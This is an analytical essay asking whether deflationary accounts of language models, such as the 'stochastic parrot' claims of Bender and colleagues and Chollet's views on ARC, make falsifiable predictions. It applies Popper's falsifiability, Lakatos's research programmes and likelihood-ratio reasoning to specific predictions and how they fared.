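# Whether Deflationary Accounts of Language Models Make Falsifiable Predictions

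## What are deflationary accounts, and what makes a claim testable?

A deflationary account of a language model explains the model's success by its training data alone. On this account, the model retrieves, recombines or interpolates between training examples, and it neither reasons nor understands. An inflationary account credits the model with at least some reasoning, understanding or other mental capacity. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction and adds that few people hold an entirely deflationary or entirely inflationary view. For example, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language models lack semantic understanding, which is a narrower claim than denying them every mental capacity.

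Much of the dispute over systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini concerns the objection that deflationary accounts can be adjusted to fit whatever a model does next, and so predict nothing. Whether this objection is fair depends on which deflationary claim someone is making and on what makes a claim testable.

### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Training uses a very large body of text, including encyclopedias, books, academic articles, websites and computer code. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output,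 so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. The largest version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. To write text, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers then usually train the model further. In one method, people compare answers, and a second model learns to estimate which ones people prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Another method uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or a coding task with tests. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to correct ones. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes models of this kind as imitating successful reasoners and then refining the process.

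These methods complicate the phrase "it only predicts the next token". The model still produces one token at a time, but the last method rewarded correct answers, whether or not the steps matched anything a person had written. The phrase "training data" is also less clear, because the model wrote the attempts that were rewarded. Anyone who claims that a model retrieves its answers from training data has to say whether those attempts count as training data.

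Even for the first stage of training, we can infer less from the phrase "next-token prediction" about how a model works than people tend to assume. Predicting the token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, and finishing the syllogism about Socrates is a logic task. The training objective is compatible with a model learning to reason in order to predict such tokens, or predicting them some other way.

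### Four claims about where the answers come from

The simplest deflationary claim is that the model retrieves stored text. The idea goes back to a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, now usually called Blockhead. A huge team of programmers has typed in a good reply to anything a questioner might ask, and the machine looks the replies up. Millière and Buckner suggest treating "this model is a Blockhead" as a null hypothesis, to be held until evidence overturns it. This default is plausible because neural networks can memorize millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to learn, and plaintiffs suing OpenAI have documented long passages of copyrighted text that its models reproduced word for word. The claim is also easy to test. A model that only retrieves stored text cannot answer a question whose answer appears nowhere in its training data, so one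 clean case of such an answer refutes the claim. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models do more than retrieve stored text.

Retrieval can also mean recalling a solution template and filling in new details. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares the model to a student who has seen many worked examples and matches each new problem to one of them. Such a student copes well with new numbers, so testing the claim means adding a twist that breaks the format. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati defends a looser version that he calls approximate retrieval, in which the model reconstructs a probable completion word by word, mixing and matching as it goes.

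Recombination, or mixing and matching, is the claim that a model produces new output by joining parts found in its training data. The usual image is a parrot that rearranges sounds it has overheard. What the claim rules out depends on the size of the parts. If they are whole sentences, any chatbot can refute the claim by writing a new sentence. If they are single tokens, every possible output is a recombination, including the first proof of a theorem, so the claim rules out nothing. A testable version has to specify a size in between. Millière and Buckner grant that models blend patterns from their training data into new outputs, but they also observe that many empiricist philosophers thought sufficiently flexible copying of past experience could be the basis of intelligence. On that view, describing a model's output as recombination is hardly deflationary.

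The claim that a model interpolates is more mathematical. Interpolation is prediction inside the region that the training examples cover. It relies on the idea that similar inputs should yield similar outputs, which *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) treats as the core of pattern recognition. A model that only interpolates should fail on inputs far from its training examples. Testing this requires a measure of distance and a boundary for the region, and when the data has thousands of dimensions, the choice of boundary can determine whether a model counts as interpolating before anyone runs a test. The same paper argues that language models can work anywhere on a spectrum from pattern recognition to step-by-step reasoning, depending on the structure of their training data, and that they fall back on pattern recognition when the next step is ambiguous.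 If so, a deflationary claim could be true of a model on one task and false on another.

### The claim that the model does not understand

People can easily slide from any of these claims to the claim that the model lacks understanding or does not really reason. Kambhampati acknowledges the gap between the two. He writes that he is interested in whether models do principled reasoning, not in whether they can "fake reasoning" by giving correct answers from memory and pattern finding. But if any correct answer might be fake, then no number of correct answers counts against him, so he needs another kind of test, and he has one, which is described below. An argument that Bender and three co-authors published in 2021 is even harder to test. As Grzankowski and colleagues summarize it, the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so no communicative intent lies behind the text.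 This is a claim about the model's history, which nothing the model writes later can change.

None of this makes the claim false or meaningless. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead would not be intelligent however well it talked, because intelligence depends partly on how a system arrives at its answers. Someone might test a claim about inner workings by examining them, but nobody can refute it with a benchmark score or use it to predict that a model will fail at a task.

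Claims that use the word "just" are similarly hard to test. "It's just matrix multiplication" and "it's just next-token prediction" fit any output, much as "it's just matter in motion" fits anything a person does. Grzankowski and colleagues complain that such explanations can account for any result in retrospect but don't predict any. They consider the reply that deflationary accounts do make a prediction, namely that performance should drop when someone changes small details of a familiar test. They answer that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial pattern matching. A model that learned by predicting tokens might rely on superficial pattern matching or might have a general ability, so the fact that it was trained this way doesn't predict whether its performance will be fragile or robust.

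The testable content of slogans such as "just next-token predictors" seems to lie in whatever people add to them. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people who call a model "just" a look-up table also imply, without arguing for it, that the model cannot handle out-of-distribution data (data from a different source or pattern than its training data). Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise ask for further justification of the "just next-token predictors" label. These are fair complaints about rhetoric, but the unargued implication is the most useful part of the claim for testing, because it could turn out to be wrong.

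### What a theory forbids

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory should be able to turn out wrong. He recalled the origins of this idea in a lecture on what separates science from pseudo-science (Popper 1957, *Science*). In Vienna in 1919, he described to the psychologist Alfred Adler a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler could have explained anything. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another man dies trying to save the child. In Adler's theory, both men suffer from feelings of inferiority. The first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue.

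Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. Photographs from the eclipse of 1919 could have shown no shift at all, which would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded from such cases that a good theory forbids certain outcomes, and that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes a footnote in which he also requires people to agree, before a test, which observations would refute the theory.

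By this standard, "the model retrieves stored text" is testable, like Einstein's theory, while "the model just predicts the next token" is untestable, like Adler's. But Popper thought untestable theories could still have value. He believed that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly and that their ideas might one day become part of a testable psychology. The claim that language models lack understanding likewise shouldn't be dismissed just because it can't yet be tested.

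### Auxiliary assumptions

Real tests are usually less clear-cut than the eclipse example suggests. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with many auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about their instruments, and when the prediction fails, they cannot tell from logic alone which of these is wrong. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, and it is now called the Duhem-Quine thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers kept the theory and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth should be and found Neptune in 1846.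 When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

Tests of language models have the same structure. Kambhampati's group gave GPT-4 planning problems, and it solved about 30% of those from Blocks World, a classic exercise in stacking blocks. To find out whether it was planning or retrieving, the group changed the names of the actions and objects, reasoning that unfamiliar names make approximate retrieval harder but leave the plan unchanged. GPT-4's performance collapsed, while ordinary planning software had no trouble. This is a good test of a real prediction, but it assumes that strange names would not hinder something that can plan. That holds for planning software, which treats names as arbitrary symbols, but a person would probably also do worse on a puzzle written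 in unfamiliar words, and we wouldn't conclude from this that the person cannot plan.

When a model fails a test, an inflationist can therefore blame the auxiliary assumption. In linguists' terms, the model may have the competence (the underlying ability) but fail in performance (the display of that ability on a particular occasion). Sometimes this is clearly correct. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so Grzankowski and colleagues liken the failure to a limit of perception. When a model passes, deflationists can say that the test, or something close to it, was in the training data. Outsiders can seldom check this because developers mostly keep their training data secret.

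A theory can depend on an auxiliary assumption for all of its testable content. Surprisal theory, in psycholinguistics, holds that a word is harder to read the more surprising it is, as measured by a language model. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) shows that for any pattern of reading difficulty, someone could build a language model that reproduces it. The theory therefore rules out no results until researchers specify which language model to use. In practice, they assumed that the right one was the distribution that generated the training text, which implies that a model that fits the text better should also predict reading times better. That assumption failed because, beyond a certain size, larger models predict reading times less well.

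### Rescues that add predictions and rescues that do not

Popper's rule is not enough if a scientist can always blame an auxiliary assumption. Popper knew this, and he condemned assumptions added ad hoc to save a refuted theory. Imre Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, thought this too sweeping, since by that standard astronomers should have dropped Newton's theory long before Einstein. Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Its supporters refuse to give up the hard core that these theories share. When predictions fail, they instead revise the "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around it.

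The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the two conditions for what Lakatos called a progressive programme: each revision must predict something that earlier versions did not, and some of those new predictions must come true. A programme that does not meet both is degenerating. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos used Halley's comet as his example of success. Halley worked from Newton's theory and a short stretch of the comet's path to predict a return after seventy-two years, and the comet came back after both men had died. Lakatos's example of failure was Marxism, whose followers explained each failed prediction after the event.

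An ad hoc change removes a failed prediction and adds no new one. The Vulcan hypothesis was wrong but not ad hoc, because astronomers could look for the planet and fail to find it. Now suppose a language model passes a test that its critics expected it to fail, and a critic replies that it must have seen similar problems in training. That reply is ad hoc unless the critic also says which problems and predicts that the model will fail on a version that doesn't resemble them. Lakatos thought that a research programme could take decades to become progressive, and that it was not dishonest to stick with a degenerating one as long as its record stayed public.

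### The likelihood ratio

Popper and Lakatos help to sort claims, but they do not say how much a single result should change anyone's confidence in a claim. The standard tool for that is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival.

likelihood ratio = P(result | hypothesis A) / P(result | hypothesis B)

Suppose a deflationary account gives a model a 10% chance of passing some test, and an inflationary rival gives it 60%. If the model passes, the result favours the rival by six to one. If it fails, the chances are 90% and 40%, so the result favours the deflationary account by 2.25 to one. A person multiplies the odds they started with by this ratio. Someone who began at four to one for the deflationary account should end up, after a pass, at three to two for the rival. A second pass on an unrelated test would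 multiply the odds by six again. Treating ten puzzles of the same type as ten unrelated tests, however, exaggerates the evidence.

Compare a description that fits a pass and a failure equally well. It has no number of its own, so its holder can always match the rival's: 60% for a pass, 40% for a failure. The ratio is then one to one whatever happens, and the test was a waste of time as far as that description is concerned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states the general condition. Two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if there is some possible outcome to which they give different probabilities. (A firm commitment to fifty-fifty would be another matter. Over a hundred independent tests it predicts about fifty passes where the rival predicts sixty, and that difference is measurable.)

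Deflationary accounts rarely include numerical probabilities. "Performance will be fragile" gives only a direction, and the strict school of statisticians described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* would refuse to compute a likelihood ratio from it. But bounds on the probabilities are often good enough. If a deflationist gives a model at most a 20% chance of passing a test, and a rival gives it at least 50%, then a pass favours the rival by at least 2.5 to one.

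These probabilities should also account for auxiliary assumptions. Suppose, as before, that the probability of a pass is 10% under the deflationary account and 60% under its rival, but that there is also a 30% chance that the test leaked into the training data, in which case the model would pass 95% of the time on either account. The probability of a pass is now 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 36%, under the deflationary account and about 71% under the rival, so the ratio falls from six to one to about two to one. A deflationist who cites leakage after a pass is therefore making a legitimate point, provided that the 30% estimate was stated before the test. Raising it to 90% only after seeing the result is the kind of adjustment that Popper and Lakatos criticized.

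## What did the stochastic parrot papers predict?

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper, but most of the predictions that people argue about come from one published a year earlier. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning, in their definition, is a relation M that pairs expressions with the communicative intents they can evoke:

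M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, which is not part of the text.

To conclude from this definition that text cannot teach meaning, Bender and Koller need a further premise, that text contains too little information for a learner to work out which intents go with which expressions. That premise has consequences that could turn out to be false, and they drew out several in thought experiments.

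### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

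Bender and Koller thought the octopus might well pass for B as long as the conversation stayed at small talk. It could even write new sentences of the kind B used to write. So their argument did not rule out fluent conversation.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A may accept this reply. The thought experiment therefore rules out less than it seems to, because the octopus can still pass for B even though it cannot build the catapult or offer real improvements to it.

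In a stricter test, an angry bear is chasing A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus's reply would give it away. They also tried the question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its completions was advice to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They thought the completions were useless because GPT-2 did not know what the prompt meant.

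Current chatbots can suggest improvements to a catapult and give sensible advice about bears. One critic of the paper has pointed out that the right advice depends on the bear, since people should fight back against some kinds and play dead with others, and that models answer correctly when the question specifies the kind. But a defender could say that the comparison is unfair, because these models were trained on a great deal of text about bears and catapults, whereas the octopus has read only what two islanders wrote to each other.

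Bender and Koller largely ruled out that defence. They wrote that their point holds however much text there is and however long the octopus listens. If so, a model that learned only from text and then gave good advice about bears would count against their argument.

"Climbing towards NLU" predicts that the octopus's use of language will "eventually diverge" from that of someone who understands, and that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". It also allows that memorizing a great many responses might produce high scores on tests where nobody expects perfection. Together, these statements amount to the claim that the system would fail some test. One failure would confirm that claim, but no number of passes could refute it, because a more sensitive test might always exist. Popper wanted theories that a single failed prediction could refute, even if no number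 of successes could prove them.

### Java, photographs and "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller also predicted failure in two narrower thought experiments. In one, a language model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never sees a program's inputs and outputs, and then has to say what a program will output. In the other, a model learns from English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and then has to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admitted that the tests were unfair, and said that this was the point, because the training data lacked what the model needed.

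Models now often do both, but not under these conditions. Developers usually train them on images paired with text, and public code contains many examples of what programs return. Bender and Koller considered one kind of example, the unit test, a short piece of code that states the correct output for a given input. They accepted that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

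That last condition is hard to defend because unit tests are also text. Predicting the answer in a test of an addition function requires no special ability beyond what is needed to complete "2 + 2 =". Ordinary text also often links expressions to what they stand for, so the line between learning from form and learning from something more is less clear than the thought experiments suggest.

The clearest prediction is in an appendix to Bender and Koller's paper. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals" and printed five of its attempts. Four gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a story. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only to predict text. This rules out a particular output from a particular class of systems, and it doesn't depend on what happens by some unspecified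 future date.

The prediction failed almost immediately. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that same year and had trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few examples, although its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. GPT-3 may have memorized that three plus five is eight, but the prediction would still be wrong, because the claim was that no pure language model could complete the sentence. Even a Blockhead, a machine that only looks up stored responses, could complete it if the answer were stored. The paper did not make the more interesting claim that no pure language model can add numbers it has never seen added.

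They also discussed systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If these became as accurate as systems that learn from translated examples, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They added that, in that case, accurate translation would not require understanding. They deserve credit for saying this in advance, but the same reply is available for any task, because whenever a text-only system masters something, one can say that the task never required meaning.

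### What the 2021 paper added

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about issues such as the environmental impact of large models and the abusive or biased text in their training data. The passage that gave the paper its title describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to go together, "without any reference to meaning".

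This is a recombination claim, and like others of its kind, it does not specify the size of the parts. It also does not name a task at which models will fail. The paper comes closest to a prediction when it states that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This implies that models will fail at every other task, but it is of little use without a list of those tasks made in advance. Without that list, any task at which a model succeeds can be counted as one that only requires manipulating form.

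### The restriction to models trained only on text

The obvious defence of both papers is that today's chatbots are not language models in the papers' sense. This defence is not ad hoc, because both papers included the restriction before the chatbots succeeded. In 2020, Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system "trained only on the task of string prediction", and the 2021 paper used much the same definition. Bender and Koller added that their arguments do not apply to systems trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, where the data also specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also allowed that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that those data reflect people's intents.

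The 2020 argument is restricted to systems trained on linguistic form alone. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are also trained on ratings, which carry some information about whether an answer was what the person wanted. That seems a lot like information about communicative intent, so the argument, on its own terms, doesn't settle anything about these systems. Someone who keeps the restriction doesn't have to worry about what they can do, but can't cite the argument as proof that they understand nothing.

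Bender, like others, has applied the phrase "stochastic parrot" to ChatGPT and similar systems. She did so in the slides for a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (2024), while noting that these systems are designed to favour text that human raters will score highly. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, wrote in 2026 that whole "AI systems", as opposed to the language models inside them, do not count as stochastic parrots. Bender's extension of the phrase may be right, but it needs its own argument. She could argue, for instance, that ratings contain too little information about people's intents for a model to learn meaning from them, and researchers could investigate that claim.

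### A dispute about how many predictions failed

Critics of the two papers disagree about how wrong the predictions were. One commenter said in a 2024 online discussion that the papers had made many falsifiable claims, that nearly all of them were quickly falsified, and that the criteria were then changed. He pointed out that language models could already handle the original prompts in 2020. He also cited Flamingo, which adds image input to a language model without changing the model's parameters, as a sign that models trained on text have learned a good deal about what things look like.

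Another commenter went through the claims one by one and found that only "Three plus five equals" had failed. He thought that an octopus that had seen only trivial notes probably couldn't advise on catapults, and that neither the Java claim nor the claim about photographs had been refuted. These claims seemed to him likely to be true and not very interesting. A third participant reread the 2021 paper and found no claims about specific prompts in it.

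The second commenter has the better argument about Java and photographs. Flamingo is suggestive, but it did not meet the conditions of the thought experiment because its developers trained the connecting parts on images together with text. The second commenter seems too generous about the octopus, though. The first commenter replied that the islanders talk about much more than trivia, and Bender and Koller's remark that the quantity of text is irrelevant supports that reply. Still, "many" is an exaggeration. The papers made one precise prediction, which failed, and several others that either had no deadline or came with conditions nobody has met.

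### Seven claims under one name

Since 2021 people have used "stochastic parrot" for a whole family of claims. A taxonomy published in 2026 distinguishes seven of them.

| Version | What it claims | Could a result refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model strings tokens together according to how often they followed one another in training | Yes, and this has happened |
| Unreasoning | The model lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning | Yes, if someone specifies the operations |
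| Optimization-artifact | Apparent reasoning is a surface pattern left by training, and will break down on unfamiliar data | Yes |
| Frozen-knowledge | The model cannot revise its beliefs, because its parameters stay fixed after training | Yes, unless only a change of parameters counts as revision |
| Social-normative | Reasoning requires a speaker whom others can hold to account | No capability could refute it |
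| Teleological | The model has no goals of its own | Only if goal-directed behaviour counts as having goals |
| Spiritual | Reasoning requires consciousness, a soul or something else that machines lack | No capability could refute it |

The Markovian version describes older language models, which counted how often one word followed a few others. It cannot be true of current models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens, so nearly every long passage is new, and a table of counts would have no entry for it. Technically, any model that reads a limited amount of text and then picks a token at random is a Markov chain, but that description rules out nothing. Probably no one involved in the 2021 paper believed the Markovian version. Bender and colleagues described the move from counting words to neural networks as a series of real changes.

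The optimization-artifact version is the most useful for testing because it predicts where a model should fail. It is also the most vulnerable to evidence such as the proofs of open mathematical problems that AI produced in 2026. The frozen-knowledge version shows how an empirical claim can turn into a definition. Since at least GPT-3, models have been able to use new information that a person types into a conversation. Someone can reply that this isn't real revision of beliefs because the parameters haven't changed, but then the claim is about what to call revision, and experiments can't test it.

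A reader of the taxonomy objected that it omits the grounding claim, which holds that words mean nothing to a system with no connection to the things they refer to. The omission is strange, since Bender and Koller argued roughly this. The claim is also partly testable, because a system without grounding should be unable to do certain things.

### Do critics move from one claim to another?

The same taxonomy includes the accusation that, because the phrase is vague, critics whose claim has failed can switch to another without admitting it. They certainly can, but a list of seven claims doesn't show that any particular critic has done so. That would require finding someone who asserted one version, saw it fail, and then asserted another without acknowledging the failure.

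Much of the apparent change in the critics' position could come from different critics making different claims. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who is often grouped with Bender, mostly argues that neural networks need explicit symbols to reason reliably, and he expects them to break down on unfamiliar cases. His view is empirical and could be proved wrong without affecting Bender's. If Marcus lost an argument about reliability and Bender then repeated hers about meaning, an observer might wrongly think that "the critics" had changed their position.

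Bender's central claim has been stable. Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, a set of slides for a talk, used the distinction between form and meaning to argue that language models don't "understand", as she had in 2020, and her 2024 lecture drew the same distinction. But her treatment of evidence seems to have changed. In 2020, she treated GPT-2's silly answers about the bear as evidence of its ignorance of meaning, whereas by 2024 she was attributing correct answers to chance.

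These two attitudes are inconsistent, because if failures are evidence for a claim, successes must be evidence against it. Suppose a system without meaning would fail the bear question 90% of the time, and a system with meaning would fail it 45% of the time. A failure then favours the absence of meaning by two to one. The chances of a good answer are 10% and 55%, so a good answer favours the presence of meaning by 5.5 to one. Bender could consistently answer that the 2020 argument was theoretical and that the GPT-2 samples only illustrated it, but then the samples would not be evidence either.

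### The reply that the phrase is only a description

Perhaps all this treats a figure of speech too much like a scientific theory. In an October 2024 interview in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender said the metaphor was meant to make vivid that language models deal only with the form of language. She now thinks the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better guide to the metaphor than the bird, which surely has an inner life. "Stochastic" means that the repetition is random, following a probability distribution, so she never meant that models copy text word for word. That December she gave a similar account on the radio, in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, calling the phrase "a way to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding".

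This reply is partly fair. It is unreasonable to criticize a metaphor for failing to forecast benchmark scores, just as it would be to expect "the brain is a computer" to predict exam results. "It learns to predict text" is also an accurate description of the first stage of training.

But the notion that the metaphor makes vivid can be true or false, and Bender clearly thinks it is true. She said in the interview that people who use the phrase as an insult take it to mean that a model has no inner life, "which is true", and that when applied to a language model this is "just a description". Describing a model this way makes a claim about it. She also seems to describe two different things, having no inner life and having only the form of language. These would need separate evidence, because a system might have no inner life and still connect words to the world.

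The phrase "stochastic parrot" has also spread well beyond the original paper. The American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of the year for 2023, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the original passage, calls it "an increasingly contested analogy" and notes that both Bender and Mitchell published updates on it in 2026. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, calls its core claim "either irrelevant or completely wrong". Which of these applies depends on how the claim is used. A description with no predictions attached is irrelevant to what a model will be able to do next year. It becomes wrong only if someone infers from it that the model will fail and the model then succeeds.

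### "Just by chance"

What Bender's claims predict depends heavily on how they are read, as a remark from her November 2024 lecture shows. She said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance." According to *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, a report in the student newspaper The Student Life, she added, "You might as well be asking a Magic 8 ball", a toy that gives a random ready-made answer to any question.

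*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) has since tested this severely, if it is read as a claim about accuracy. It contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Many began as a calculation from a recent paper, which the specialist changed so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. For example, one problem changes a published calculation about black holes from five-dimensional spacetime to four. Solving it requires adapting the equations, writing a program to solve them numerically, and taking care at the end points, where they are hard to solve numerically.

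OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run its own programs, gave the correct final answer to 49 of the 50. Suppose, far too generously, that each guess had a fifty-fifty chance of being right. The probability of getting at least 49 would be

(50 + 1) / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 22 trillion

The model still solved 92% without internet access. Chandra and colleagues could not rule out that some answers had leaked, because some of the specialists had used AI tools while working on their problems. But retrieving leaked answers isn't chance either, so "just by chance" is false as a claim about the accuracy of current systems. Bender, however, was talking about the chatbots of 2024 as a replacement for search engines, not about a model two years later that could run its own calculations.

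She probably didn't mean the remark as a claim about accuracy. On the same slide, she calls an imaginary chatbot that is right 95% of the time arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time. On the next slide, she says that even a chatbot that was always right would be a bad way to find information, because people would no longer compare sources or refine their questions. In the October interview, she explained that a model always calculates a likely next word, and that if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance".

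This is closer to a claim about meaning, that a model's correct answers don't come from grasping what the words say. On that reading, a score of 49 out of 50 is no evidence against her, because the claim doesn't imply a probability for any score. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* takes this position about as far as it can go. It grants that language models are highly proficient at producing fluent and informative text, but argues that their outputs are still meaningless. No physics problem could settle whether that is true, and accepting it gives no reason to expect the next answer to be wrong.

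The words "by chance" suggest that nothing connects what is likely to come next with what is true. A stopped clock is right by chance in this sense, and looking at it again an hour later would show this. The physics problems were a similar check. When the specialists changed the calculation, and with it the correct answer, the model's answer changed to match in nearly every case. Its answers were therefore not right by chance, because something in the system, whether the language model or the programs it wrote, was tracking the physics. This doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra understands physics, since a working clock tracks time without understanding it. But Bender's claim about meaning would be easier to defend without the words "by chance".

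## Do these accounts stretch to fit every new result?

To show that someone has stretched a theory, one needs a record of what they said before and after a result. Two critics of language models have left good records. The AI researcher François Chollet designed a test that he expected language models to fail, and he has had to explain what happened when they passed it. Gary Marcus predicted in 2024 that AI would gain most in fields where a computer can check the answers, and he cited that prediction in November 2026, after Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis.

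### Puzzles that memory should not help with

Chollet released his test, ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids made up of at most ten symbols. A rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which children have by the age of four. Every puzzle is supposed to have its own rule, so remembering other puzzles should be little help.

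In June 2024, Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a million-dollar prize for solving ARC, and Chollet explained his view of language models to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He thought a model holds a huge bank of solution templates, which he called programs. When it is given a familiar kind of problem, it retrieves the right program and fills in the new values. He pictured the bank as a smooth surface fitted to the training data, so a model can also interpolate between neighbouring programs. But on this account, it cannot put together a new program for a new kind of problem.

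A pupil who has learned the steps for solving 3x + 5 = 11 is fetching a program when she uses them to solve 4x + 2 = 10. If she knew only arithmetic and worked out the steps herself, she would be synthesizing a program. Chollet was willing to call fetching a kind of reasoning, but he thought that synthesis was much harder and that intelligence depends on it.

This account rules out success on truly novel problems such as ARC puzzles, where Chollet said a model "will fail". He also rejected an explanation that he might later have used to defend the account. Patel suggested that models did badly because they received the grids as strings of numbers, which would confuse people too. Chollet replied that models could solve small variations of ARC puzzles once they had trained on them, so reading the grids was not the difficulty. If models could synthesize even simple programs, he said, they should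 be able to do ARC.

Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% on the test within a year. If one did, he said, people would have to look at how. He would still call it memorization if a developer generated millions of similar puzzles and trained a model on them until some overlapped with the test. But he would consider it legitimate to let a model write and run code. Because he set these terms in advance, applying them later would not have been an ad hoc change.

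Chollet was less careful elsewhere in the interview. Patel brought up Google's Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed the model had found "the required template" somewhere in its vast training data. He did not say what the template was, or describe a language the model could not learn this way. His reply is ad hoc, and it could explain success with any language.

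### How Chollet read o3

Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of ARC puzzles that the organizers had kept off the internet, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier in 2024. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, and nobody had tested a version without that training. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He could have cited the training and the lack of a comparison to call the score memorization, but he did not.

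He still applied his account to the older models, which "memorize, fetch, apply", but argued that o3 worked differently. He thought it searched through many possible chains of thought, or written sequences of steps, each in effect a new program in English, until it found one that seemed to solve the puzzle.

Chollet had made this exception before he saw o3's score. In June, he told Patel that the way forward was to search for programs, using a neural network to suggest where to look, and that something like this would solve ARC.

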